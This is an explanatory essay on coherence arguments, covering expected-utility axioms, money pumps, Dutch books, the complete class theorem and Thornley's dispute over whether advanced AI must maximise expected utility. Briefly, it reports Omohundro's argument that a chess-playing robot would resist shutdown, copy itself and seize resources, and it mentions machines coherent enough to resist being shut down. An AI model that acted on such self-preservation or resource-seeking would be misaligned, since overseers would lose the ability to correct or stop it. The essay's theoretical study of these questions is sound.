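# Coherence arguments about agents: judging them by their preconditions, and what they say about nearly coherent agents

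## What coherence arguments claim and what they assume

A coherence argument starts from the disadvantages of violating certain axioms of choice and concludes that agents should, or will, satisfy those axioms. The axioms allow an agent to want anything, provided that its preferences are consistent with one another. Philosophers and economists have used such arguments since the 1920s to defend expected-utility theory, the orthodox account of choice under uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the theory's central maxim is to prefer the option with the greatest expected value, judged by the agent's own values. Since 2007, some writers on artificial intelligence have used the same reasoning to predict how very capable machines will behave.

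### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

An agent weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when it finds A at least as good as B. It strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent, written A ∼ B, when both hold. If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap, which is different from indifference. Economists often treat a preference as only a disposition to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers take it to be a judgement about which option is better, and that this judgement explains the choice. The difference matters for the first axiom below, because an agent facing two options must always choose something but need not have judged between them.

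A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. The notation pA + (1 − p)B stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A sure outcome counts as a lottery that yields that outcome with probability 1. The term also covers everyday choices with uncertain outcomes. For example, leaving home without an umbrella is a lottery between staying dry and getting wet.

Utilities are numbers that represent preferences, with higher numbers for better options. If we know only how an agent ranks some outcomes, any numbers in the right order will do, and their averages are meaningless. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two prizes the agent gets. If one pair of prizes has utilities 2 and 4 and another has 0 and 5, the first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the prizes in the same order, but the second pair now has the higher average,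 5 against 3.

Lotteries solve this problem. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 3/4, because ¼ · 0 + ¾ · 1 = ¾. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

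The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: EU(L) = Σ L(o) · u(o). An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

In a lottery, the probabilities come with the option. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has no such probabilities for the weather on the day, so she has to use her credences, which are her degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to recover both credences and utilities from preferences alone. For example, someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails shows that she thinks heads more likely. Savage's result needs a richer set of axioms than the older theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, published in 1944, which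 takes the probabilities as given and is simpler to state.

### The four axioms and the theorem

Let L, M and N be any lotteries, and let p and q be probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

- *Completeness.* Either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent can compare any two lotteries: it prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Continuity.* If L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are p and q such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N. A small enough risk of the worst option is worth running for the best one, and a large enough risk is not.
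- *Independence.* If L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people will accept a small risk of death by crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though many of them doubt continuity when N is death and L is a gain of ten dollars.

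The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is then as follows. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that, for every L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so any other function whose expectation represents the same preferences has the form a·u + b, with a > 0. Decision theorists call a result of this kind a representation theorem, because it shows that preferences with a certain structure can be described as maximising expected utility. The description concerns only the preferences, so an agent may satisfy the axioms without calculating expectations or storing a utility function.

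The axioms are preconditions of the theorem. Two more preconditions are easy to overlook because they concern the lotteries. The set of lotteries must contain every mixture of its members, so the agent needs preferences over a continuum of gambles, nearly all of which it will never face. And a lottery whose prizes are lotteries must count as identical to the single-stage lottery with the same final chances.

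### Money pumps

Gain and loss do not appear in the theorem, so an argument that agents should satisfy the axioms, or that they will come to, also has to show that violating them harms the agent. The usual way to show this is with a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a penny to swap any of these options for one it prefers. It starts with A.

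1. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a penny. The agent prefers C to A and accepts.
2. The trader offers B in exchange for C and a penny. The agent prefers B to C and accepts.
3. The trader offers A in exchange for B and a penny. The agent prefers A to B and accepts.

The agent ends up with what it started with and three pennies less, and the trader can repeat the trades. Its preferences violate transitivity, which requires A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C, because the agent strictly prefers C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, since u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A).

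The pump needs to charge the agent only once. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) takes his agent round the same circle of trades and asks for payment only at the last step. The pump does require that the agent care about pennies, that its preferences be for A, B and C themselves and stay fixed throughout, and that it take each offer on its merits. The agent's knowledge also matters. Anyone can lose money to a trader who conceals the later offers, so *Money-Pump Arguments* requires that the agent know the whole decision problem in advance and still end up paying for something it could have kept for free.

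Circular preferences can waste an agent's resources even when there is no trader to exploit them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, describes someone who prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives in circles, wasting time and energy.

Other axioms need different money pumps. For independence, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, uses a version of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, and many also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. With the utility of winning nothing set at 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 · u($5m). The second requires 0.45 · u($5m) > 0.5 · u($1m), and doubling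 both sides gives 0.9 · u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss in which heads means winning nothing, so independence requires the same choice in both.

Yudkowsky uses a switch to turn the conflict into a loss. The switch determines whether the agent gets a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the agent wins nothing. The switch starts at the certain million. Before the toss, the agent compares a 50% chance of $1 million with a 45% chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, the agent then compares a certain $1 million with a 90% chance of $5 million, and pays a second penny to move the switch back. It ends up two pennies worse off than if it had left the switch alone, or one penny worse off if the coin lands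 heads.

Both agents have followed a dominated strategy, a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The definition does not require money or any other common currency. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then an orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing, however she values apples against oranges.

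### The argument in three lines

Applied to artificial agents, the coherence argument runs:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.

"Liable" in the first line means that the agent would pursue such a strategy in at least one possible situation, whether or not that situation ever arises. The second line is a forecast about technology, so mathematics cannot establish it. Like the theorem, the conclusion concerns only how the agents' behaviour can be described, and leaves open how they work inside.

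Philosophers such as Gustafsson draw a different conclusion from money pumps, that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms. This requirement can hold even if people violate the axioms. The AI version of the argument predicts that machines will satisfy them, so it needs a reason to think that they will.

The phrase "coherence theorem" has two senses. The broad sense covers any theorem that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some way or incur some penalty, and theorems that derive a mathematical structure from a consistency property. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses this sense. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem qualifies, and the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) calls it the classical coherence theorem in *Math for AI Safety*. In the narrow sense, a coherence theorem would be a proof of the first line of the argument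 above. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) denies that any such proof exists in *There are no coherence theorems*.

### Where the argument comes from

The oldest arguments of this type are about belief. In 1926 Frank Ramsey observed that a person whose credences break the laws of probability will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti reached the same result independently in the 1930s. Ramsey also sketched a way to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences, nearly three decades before Savage, but he never gave a full proof. Money pump arguments apply the same idea to preferences, and Donald Davidson and two colleagues published an early one in 1955.

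Omohundro applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence. In the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that self-improvement leads systems to converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In an appendix, he presented expected-utility theory as resting solely on the avoidance of "vulnerabilities", or ways of losing resources without benefit. In a second paper, Omohundro (2008) argued that, unless its designers were very careful, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources from others, since all of these help it win more games.

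His lecture gives the reason to expect compliance. Omohundro argued that competitors and natural selection push agents to remove only the irrationalities that somebody is currently exploiting. But a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for every possible vulnerability and have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". That proviso matters because removing the last inconsistency may well use more resources than the inconsistency wastes.

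Yudkowsky's essay, written for Arbital, did much to set the vocabulary of the later debate. It describes a "large family of coherence theorems" that all point towards probabilities and utilities, though Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments, not mathematical proofs. He also grants that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute for complicated problems, but argues that a powerful machine's remaining lapses would be too subtle for humans to notice, so it would look coherent to them, "at least approximately".

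### Agents that nearly satisfy the axioms

The theorem is exact, so it doesn't address agents that only nearly satisfy its axioms. Preferences have an expected-utility representation if and only if they satisfy all four axioms without exception. People violate the axioms by choosing as Allais predicted. For machines, Levine considers it a serious drawback that the classical picture assumes unbounded computation, both to update beliefs exactly and to search through exponentially many possible futures. This assumption is an idealisation, a deliberate falsehood that makes the theory tractable. Real agents are at best nearly coherent, which can mean that they violate the axioms in few places or that they violate them by small amounts.

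A machine's choices might all fit one utility function, except that it prefers vanilla to strawberry, strawberry to chocolate, and chocolate to vanilla. A reader who commented on *There are no coherence theorems* had a similar case in mind, in which a very powerful AI satisfies the axioms everywhere "except for one tiny thing that does not matter or will never come up". He granted that such a machine strictly has no utility function, but thought this made little difference to the arguments about risk. The opposing view is that the theorem implies nothing about this machine, because the machine doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so anyone who expects the rest of its behaviour to look like utility maximisation needs another reason to expect it. The two positions leave open the partly mathematical question of whether an agent that nearly satisfies the axioms must nearly maximise expected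 utility, and of how to measure "nearly" for both the axioms and the maximisation.

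## Stating the argument and checking the theorem's preconditions

"Capable agents are expected-utility maximisers, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem" could mean that such agents ought to satisfy the theorem's axioms, that they will, that we can model them as if they did, or that we should build them to. These claims are affected differently if a precondition fails or the agent only nearly satisfies the axioms. To judge a coherence argument, we should first write it out so that its conclusion states which claim it makes, then list the theorem's assumptions and check whether the agent meets them.

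### Four uses of a theorem

A program that orders flour for a chain of bakeries has a preferential gap between cheap flour that arrives late and expensive flour that arrives on time, so it prefers neither. If the program were indifferent, a small discount on one would settle the choice. The discount doesn't settle it, so the program's preferences violate completeness.

If someone uses the theorem to support the norm that the program ought to rank the two orders, the violation is no objection, because agents can fail to meet a norm. Critics have to argue either that the gap is not a fault, perhaps because neither order is really better, or that no program could do the computation needed to close every such gap. The norm also needs support from outside the theorem, because the mathematics contains no claim about what agents ought to do.

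A failed precondition weakens a prediction more, because the theorem implies nothing about what a program with a preferential gap will do. Anyone who still expects the program to become an expected-utility maximiser needs a reason to think that the gap will close. Perhaps the bakery's engineers will notice it, or a competitor with better software will drive the bakery out of business. These are causal claims that need their own evidence. The precondition may also fail for every real agent. Commenting on *There are no coherence theorems*, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argued that all real agents use resources to compute and so have incomplete preferences. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and is one of Thornley's critics, agreed and added that no real agent is a perfect Bayesian reasoner either.

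The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is an "if and only if", so one gap shows that no utility function represents the program's preferences exactly. A function that reproduces 98 of every 100 orders would still be useful to a flour supplier as an approximate description, but the evidence for it is the record of orders, and the theorem adds nothing to that evidence.

Thornley, crediting the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, points out that an observer who sees only an agent's decisions, and knows nothing about its preferences, can rationalise any behaviour as maximising expected utility. For example, an agent might pay to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. It is wasting money if its preferences are about flavours, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if they are about whole sequences of trades. Thornley concludes that a coherence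 argument yields no prediction until we specify what the preferences are about.

An engineer can choose to make the axioms true of a program by giving it a utility function. By the theorem, the program must then rank every pair of lotteries, including those she has never thought about. She may instead want the program to violate an axiom. The forecaster Nuño Sempere describes a system whose makers train it to recognise unfamiliar situations and do nothing in them. It keeps the default option there whatever trade anyone offers, so Sempere counts its preferences as incomplete. If they are, its makers can use the theorem to conclude that it has no utility function.

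The norm and the prediction are easy to confuse because the same money pump seems to support both. Thornley proposed that an agent could escape a money pump by taking account of options it has already turned down. Gustafsson, who defends the norm, objected that at the moment of choice the agent has no reason to care about options that are no longer available. Thornley was willing to grant this. He was disputing the claim that advanced machines will satisfy the axioms, so he only needed it to be possible that a machine would take its past choices into account, with or without a good reason. He added that most people don't choose in the purely forward-looking way that Gustafsson's argument requires. Gustafsson replied that many people may be irrational, which defends the norm without supporting the prediction.

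### Three representation theorems

Thornley's audit is an example of the second step. He compared each result that other authors had cited as a coherence theorem with the argument's first premise, that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if it cannot be represented as maximising expected utility.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leads from the four axioms to a utility function and contains nothing about gain or loss. To reach the argument's first line, one would also have to show that an agent that violates any of the axioms will pursue a dominated strategy in some situation. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but Thornley stresses that their conclusions are not theorems. They depend on assumptions about how agents behave, such as the assumption that an agent ignores what it has already turned down.

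In Savage's theorem, the agent ranks acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every way the world might be. The conclusion is stronger because the theorem recovers credences as well as utilities, but it still has no bearing on whether an agent that violates Savage's axioms loses anything.

The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s, does not distinguish acts from outcomes. The agent ranks propositions, such as "it rains and I have left my umbrella at home". If the ranking is complete and transitive, and some further conditions hold, the agent can be assigned credences and utilities that make the value of each proposition the probability-weighted average of the values of the ways it could be true. Thornley reaches the same verdict on this theorem as on the other two.

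All three theorems assume a complete ranking, so none of them shows why an agent should have one. Omohundro seemed to show this in 2007, when he claimed to derive expected utility from the avoidance of vulnerabilities alone. Thornley finds two mistakes in the derivation. First, Omohundro's money pump rules out cycles of strict preference, but he treats this as establishing transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, and has a preferential gap between A and C, has no cycle and still violates transitivity. Omohundro also assumes that a transitive relation ranks every pair, which amounts to assuming completeness. Second, he leaves out continuity. His argument for choices under risk is what he calls a simpler variant of a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green, and Thornley reports that Green assumed continuity along with every other von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence.

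### Dutch books and Cox's theorem

Dutch book arguments do concern losses. If an agent's credence is 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it won't, it will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. It spends £1.20 and receives £1 whether or not it rains. In Thornley's formulation, an agent's credences violate the axioms of probability if and only if someone can induce it to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. A second version of the argument applies to how an agent changes its credences. The agent avoids a guaranteed loss only if it updates by conditionalisation, which means that after learning E, its new credence in any claim equals its old credence in that claim given E.

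Thornley objects that these results constrain only credences. A weather forecaster with flawless credences can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no utility function represents her preferences. The arguments assume that an agent values money and will buy and sell bets at the prices its credences imply, but they don't show that its other preferences are coherent.

Cox's theorem is also about belief, but it doesn't involve bets, preferences or losses. It assumes that degrees of belief obey certain rules. Yudkowsky's example is that an agent should end up with the same beliefs whether it learns A and then B or B and then A. It follows that degrees of belief that obey the rules are isomorphic to probabilities, meaning they differ from probabilities at most in the scale used to express them.

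### The complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to the first line of the argument. It involves both domination and expected utility, and it derives the agent's credences instead of assuming them. Thornley quotes a commentary on Yudkowsky's essay that treats this theorem and Savage's as the main coherence theorems and objects that critics attack von Neumann and Morgenstern's instead. According to the commentary, a system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser "under some probabilistic model" or throws resources away.

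The theorem is about policies, which are rules for choosing an action after making an observation. Suppose a woman decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. A day with the umbrella has utility 6 whatever the weather, a dry day without it has 10, and a wet day without it has 0. The morning sky is cloudy on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry days. If she takes the umbrella only when the sky is cloudy, her average utility is 0.8 · 6 + 0.2 · 0 = 4.8 on wet days and 0.2 · 6 + 0.8 · 10 = 9.2 on dry days. The same calculation gives these averages for her other policies.

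| Policy | Average utility on wet days | Average utility on dry days |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 6 | 6 |
| Never take it | 0 | 10 |
| Take it if the sky is cloudy | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| Take it if the sky is clear | 1.2 | 6.8 |

The last policy does worse than the third in both kinds of weather, so the third dominates it. None of the other three dominates another, because in any pair, one does better on wet days and the other does better on dry days.

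Let p be her credence that it will rain. The expected utilities of the four policies, in the order of the table, are 6, 10 − 10p, 9.2 − 4.4p and 6.8 − 5.6p. Never taking the umbrella is best when p is below 1/7, following the clouds is best between 1/7 and 8/11, and always taking the umbrella is best above 8/11. The last policy is never best, because its expected utility is lower than the third's at every p. So the three undominated policies are exactly the ones that maximise expected utility for some credence.

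The theorem generalises this pattern. As Thornley states it, no other policy strictly dominates an agent's policy if and only if the agent's policy maximises expected utility relative to some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability.

We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with its utility on wet days on one axis and its utility on dry days on the other. If the agent may also toss a coin to choose between policies, the available points fill the region between the original four. An undominated policy lies on the upper-right edge of this region, with no available point above it and to its right. A straight line through the policy's point can then separate the region from all the points that would dominate the policy. The slope of this line gives the ratio of the two credences. With more than two kinds of circumstances, the line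 becomes a hyperplane.

This argument needs the numbers 6, 10 and 0. To assign them, the agent must already be able to compare every outcome with every other, and her comparisons must be transitive. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes completeness and transitivity, so it doesn't apply to agents whose preferences lack either. Suppose the walker has a preferential gap between getting soaked with her hands free and carrying an umbrella through the rain, so her preferences are incomplete. Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences has no real-valued utility function, so no list of numbers can represent her policy. The proof then has no point through which to draw a hyperplane, and without the hyperplane it can't derive her credences.

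The umbrella example makes a further assumption that Thornley does not emphasise. The entry 4.8 is an average over cloudy and clear mornings, so the table already assumes that the walker maximises expected utility when she knows the chances. The theorem adds that she must also act as if she had credences about the weather itself. This is a powerful result about agents that already have utilities, but it gives no reason for an agent to have them.

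When a theorem's precondition fails, the theorem proves neither its conclusion nor the opposite. The complete class theorem therefore can't be used to show that an agent with a preferential gap pursues dominated strategies, but it doesn't follow that the agent avoids them. A reader of *There are no coherence theorems* pointed out that Thornley had shown only that nobody had proved the first line, not that it was false. Thornley replied that he thinks it is provably false, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every dominated strategy if it follows a suitable policy. That claim needs its own argument, because checking the theorem's preconditions can't establish it.

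### The dispute over words

Much of the reaction to Thornley's post was about its title. The researcher Jaime Sevilla wrote that "of course" the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a coherence theorem, because it implies that agents with four intuitive properties can be represented as utility maximisers. Habryka called the title plainly wrong and said a web search for Thornley's definition turned up only Thornley's own post.

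Thornley's more important answer to Habryka was that the definition doesn't matter. Even if the word "coherence" is deleted from the first line of the argument, no theorem on the list implies that line. He also answered that his usage is standard, but his evidence for this is mixed. The appendix to his post collects passages in which writers claim that an agent that fails to maximise expected utility will make itself worse off by its own standards. But it also includes Arbital's entry on coherence theorems, which uses the broad sense. Both senses were in use before he wrote, and some authors shifted between them.

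Another commenter preferred Yudkowsky's looser formula, on which we can regard any agent that avoids some self-defeating behaviour X as having some coherence property Y. Thornley replied that however one fills in X and Y, either no theorem will match the result or the matching theorem will not support the argument's conclusion. The commenter saw no problem with the second possibility, because the definition of a term should not guarantee the validity of every argument that uses it. Thornley agreed that people may use the term for whatever category they like, but he objected to a premise that is false on one reading and fails to support the conclusion on the other.

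His complaint suggests testing any argument of this kind by keeping to one sense of "coherence theorem" throughout. In the broad sense, the first line becomes "there are theorems that link good behaviour to consistency". This is true, but combined with the premise that advanced machines will not pursue dominated strategies, it doesn't imply that they will maximise expected utility. In the narrow sense, the argument is valid, but no theorem on Thornley's list proves its first line.

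A related reply is that theorems still exist when their assumptions fail in practice. Habryka made this point with an analogy to theorems about voting. Shah made it more generally, noting that theorems typically have the form "suppose X, then Y" and asking what X is if not an assumption. Thornley called X an antecedent. "Suppose James is a bachelor; then James is unmarried" is true even if James has a wife, so whoever asserts it assumes nothing about James. The reply is correct, but it doesn't affect the audit. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem remains true when an agent has preferential gaps, but we learn as little about that agent from it as we learn about a married James from the sentence about bachelors.

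Shah also thought it unreasonable to expect an English summary of a theorem to state every antecedent. Authors should mention those that readers might reject. By that standard, the summaries in Thornley's appendix still fall short, because few of them mention completeness, an assumption that many philosophers and economists reject.

### Preconditions in the notation

Shah wrote a simple coherence theorem to show that such theorems exist. Suppose there are finitely many possible worlds, and let A(w, v) be the amount of money an agent would pay to move from world w to world v. A negative amount means that somebody would have to pay the agent. Suppose also that no one can money-pump the agent, meaning that no sequence of moves that returns to its starting world has a positive total payment. Then for any three worlds, if A(w₁, w₂) > 0 and A(w₂, w₃) > 0, A(w₃, w₁) < 0. If A(w₃, w₁) were zero or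 more, moving from w₁ to w₂ to w₃ and back to w₁ would have a positive total payment, which contradicts the assumption.

Thornley accepted that this is a theorem, but it shows only that the agent's preferences contain no cycles, which is much weaker than showing that the agent has a utility function over lotteries.

In his own comments on the proof, Shah pointed out that the theorem assumes completeness without stating it, because A assigns a number to every pair of worlds. An agent with a preferential gap has no single price at which it would just be willing to move. The notation also implies that the agent's prices never change, since A takes two worlds as inputs but no date. A reader who checked only the sentences that begin with "suppose" would miss both assumptions.

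The same check applies to a more recent attempt, johnswentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). It assumes that the current state and the agent's action together determine the next state, and that the agent's values concern only the state at some final time. The agent's action may depend on the time and the current state, so an agent that considers options it turned down earlier fits the setting only if the state includes a record of them. Thornley's agents avoid money pumps by considering such options, so a reader who wants to use the theorem against them should first check what the state includes.

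### The dispute over the inference

Apart from terminology, Thornley and Shah agreed on nearly everything. Both accept that if an agent has complete preferences and doesn't pursue dominated strategies, it must be representable as maximising expected utility. An earlier version also required transitivity, but they dropped that condition. If an agent's preferences are complete, a trader can exploit any failure of transitivity. Suppose A ≽ B and B ≽ C, but not A ≽ C. Completeness then implies C ≻ A, so the trader can charge the agent for moving from A to C and bring it back to A through trades it doesn't object to. Without completeness, the agent might not rank A and C against each other, and the trader couldn't charge it for the move. This is why Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, and why Thornley thinks they fail without it.

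Even the agreed version may be too strong, because it leaves out continuity. Suppose an agent would never accept any additional risk of death for ten dollars, but prefers more money to less whenever the risks are equal. It can rank every pair of options, its ranking is transitive, and it need not waste anything it cares about. But it violates continuity, so no ordinary utility function represents its preferences. Gustafsson also offers a money pump against agents that violate continuity, but one commenter on Thornley's post doubted that such violations are exploitable in general. If the commenter is right, continuity is a missing precondition along with completeness.

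Other replies try to rescue the first line. Habryka objected that the writers cited in Thornley's appendix had never made so strong a claim. He pointed to *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, in which Grace (2021) wrote that agents that do not maximise expected utility make worse choices by their own lights "at least in some situations, though they may not arise". Thornley answered that this weaker claim was the one he was attacking. Grace allows that an agent may never meet the situation in which it would hurt itself, but Thornley denies that such a situation exists for every agent that does not maximise expected utility. Grace's proviso therefore answers a critic who says that nobody will ever build the money pump, but it does not answer Thornley's objection.

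The AI researcher Lauro Langosco weakened the conclusion instead. The standard prediction, he wrote, is that advanced machines will be coherent enough in practice that people cannot rely on their incoherence to shut them down. This is more plausible than perfect coherence, but an exact theorem does not define "coherent enough", so Langosco's version needs other support.

The most direct reply came from a critic in the LessWrong discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, who offered to finish the proof by using money pumps to establish transitivity and completeness, then applying the complete class theorem. For transitivity, the critic used the familiar circle of three trades. For completeness, the critic proposed swapping any two goods the agent cannot compare, in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump, arguing that an agent with no preference between them would not object.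 Thornley replied to the completeness argument that an agent can refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. Another reader objected that an agent may well refuse to swap two goods it cannot compare.

On the transitivity step, Thornley replied that the circle of trades rules out only cyclic preferences. A commenter then considered an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. It starts with C, pays a dollar to move to B and another to move to A, and then accepts C plus one dollar in exchange for A. It has C again and is a dollar poorer. Thornley conceded that this excludes one more kind of intransitivity, but not the kind in which the agent has a preferential gap between A and C.

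Another commenter constructed a pump for that case too. The agent gets a free choice between A and C. Because of the gap, it will sometimes take C, then pay a penny to move to B and another penny to move to A, which it could have had for free at the start. Thornley replied that an agent that knew about the later trades would recognise that it was really choosing between A and A minus two pennies, and would take A.

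That reply assumes that the agent knows all the offers in advance. The assumption is reasonable when judging whether an agent is rational, but harder to defend when predicting what a machine will do in a world where offers can come without warning. Thornley said that he had become less convinced of it for this purpose, and that there may after all be reason to expect advanced machines to have transitive preferences. His distinction between norms and predictions lets him set aside Gustafsson's claims about what agents have reason to do, but it also means he can't rely on this assumption, which only the norm can justify.

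The commenter then raised the price of A by a penny. An agent that foresees the later trades would still take A, since losing one penny is better than losing two. But without later trades, the same agent sometimes takes C even though A is free. So the agent pays to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational but denied that it is a dominated strategy, because the agent never ends up with something worse than another option it could have had. The commenter thought it was close enough to domination to justify keeping transitivity. So how much the repaired argument can prove depends partly on how broadly one defines a loss.

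The critic who had proposed the repair also suggested that Thornley's examples proved too little. The complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock either, because a rock has no preferences, and nobody takes rocks as evidence against coherence theorems. Thornley replied that a rock is the wrong example because we can represent it as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete, whereas an agent with preferential gaps prefers some things to others and can be arbitrarily powerful. The critic still wanted to see a specific sequence of inputs and choices that was incoherent without being dominated. That is a reasonable request if the aim is to predict how machines will behave, but Thornley's reply described the agent's preferences without giving such a sequence.

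Yudkowsky bases his case on many results rather than one theorem. In his essay he compared them to spotlights, and wrote that no rival to expected utility has a comparable "mass of spotlights all pointing in the same direction". In a later dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that people come to understand utility more by working through dozens of exercises than by reading a proof. Accumulated evidence can be strong even when no single item is decisive, but its strength depends on how independent the sources are, and the audit shows that these have much in common. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey, and Wald all assume complete preferences. The Dutch book arguments and Cox's theorem do not yield a utility function. The convergence is good evidence that expected utility is the natural theory for agents with complete preferences, but little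 evidence about whether agents will have them.

One commenter concluded more modestly that the theorems "strongly hint, but do not prove" that the interesting agents are expected-utility maximisers. On this view, such maximisers form a simple and natural class, and anyone who searches for the most powerful agent without a precise theory of minds will probably find something close to one. Thornley said he mainly wanted to oppose a different claim, that if people built a powerful agent that did not maximise expected utility, these theorems and money pumps would make it likely to become one that did.

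## Testing whether the argument survives without completeness

Thornley's claim that the argument's first line is provably false concerns agents with preferential gaps. We can test it by dropping completeness, keeping the rest of the argument, and asking whether an agent with gaps is still liable to pursue dominated strategies. If it is, the theorems' reliance on completeness matters little, because the threat of a money pump gives agents a reason to satisfy that axiom. If the agent can avoid all dominated strategies, the first line is false.

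Completeness is the natural axiom to drop because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume it, while his pump for completeness uses none of them. Ordinary people also seem to violate completeness often, and Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call incomplete preferences ubiquitous. They argue for revising decision theory because, under the orthodox version, people with such preferences are irrational and get no advice.

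### Telling a gap from indifference

Thornley distinguishes gaps from indifference by slightly improving one option, as the discount on flour did in the bakery example. If an agent is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, adding an eleventh bill to one makes the agent prefer that pot. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If she still prefers neither when a dollar comes with the egg, she has a gap.

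Let A+ be a slightly improved version of A and A− a slightly worsened one, and let A ∥ B mean that there is a gap between A and B. Gustafsson also uses small changes to distinguish gaps from indifference. He notes that relabelling all of an expected-utility maximiser's indifferences as gaps would make it no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap must remain after at least some small worsening of one option. He also assumes that if a gap remains after a small worsening of one option, it remains after a small worsening of the other.

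Recording which option somebody picked is not the same as running this test. For this reason, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. The people who supply the data generally have to choose one option from each pair, and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. A complete ranking fitted to their answers is therefore poor evidence that they had complete preferences.

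The previous section covered Kulveit's objection that no real agent could compute a complete ranking. Gustafsson answers that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. A calculator has a procedure for adding any two numbers, so it doesn't need to store every sum. Similarly, a finite mind could have complete preferences by having a procedure for ranking any two options. This shows that completeness is a weaker requirement than it seems, but a finite mind's procedure could still return "neither" for some pairs.

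### The two-step money pump

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for completeness in 1997, and Gustafsson develops it. The agent starts with A. It prefers A to A−, but it has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−. It knows in advance that it will face these choices:

1. Keep A, or swap it for B.
2. After a swap, keep B, or swap it for A−.

Neither swap goes against a preference. But an agent that makes both ends up with A− when it could have kept A, so it has followed a dominated strategy.

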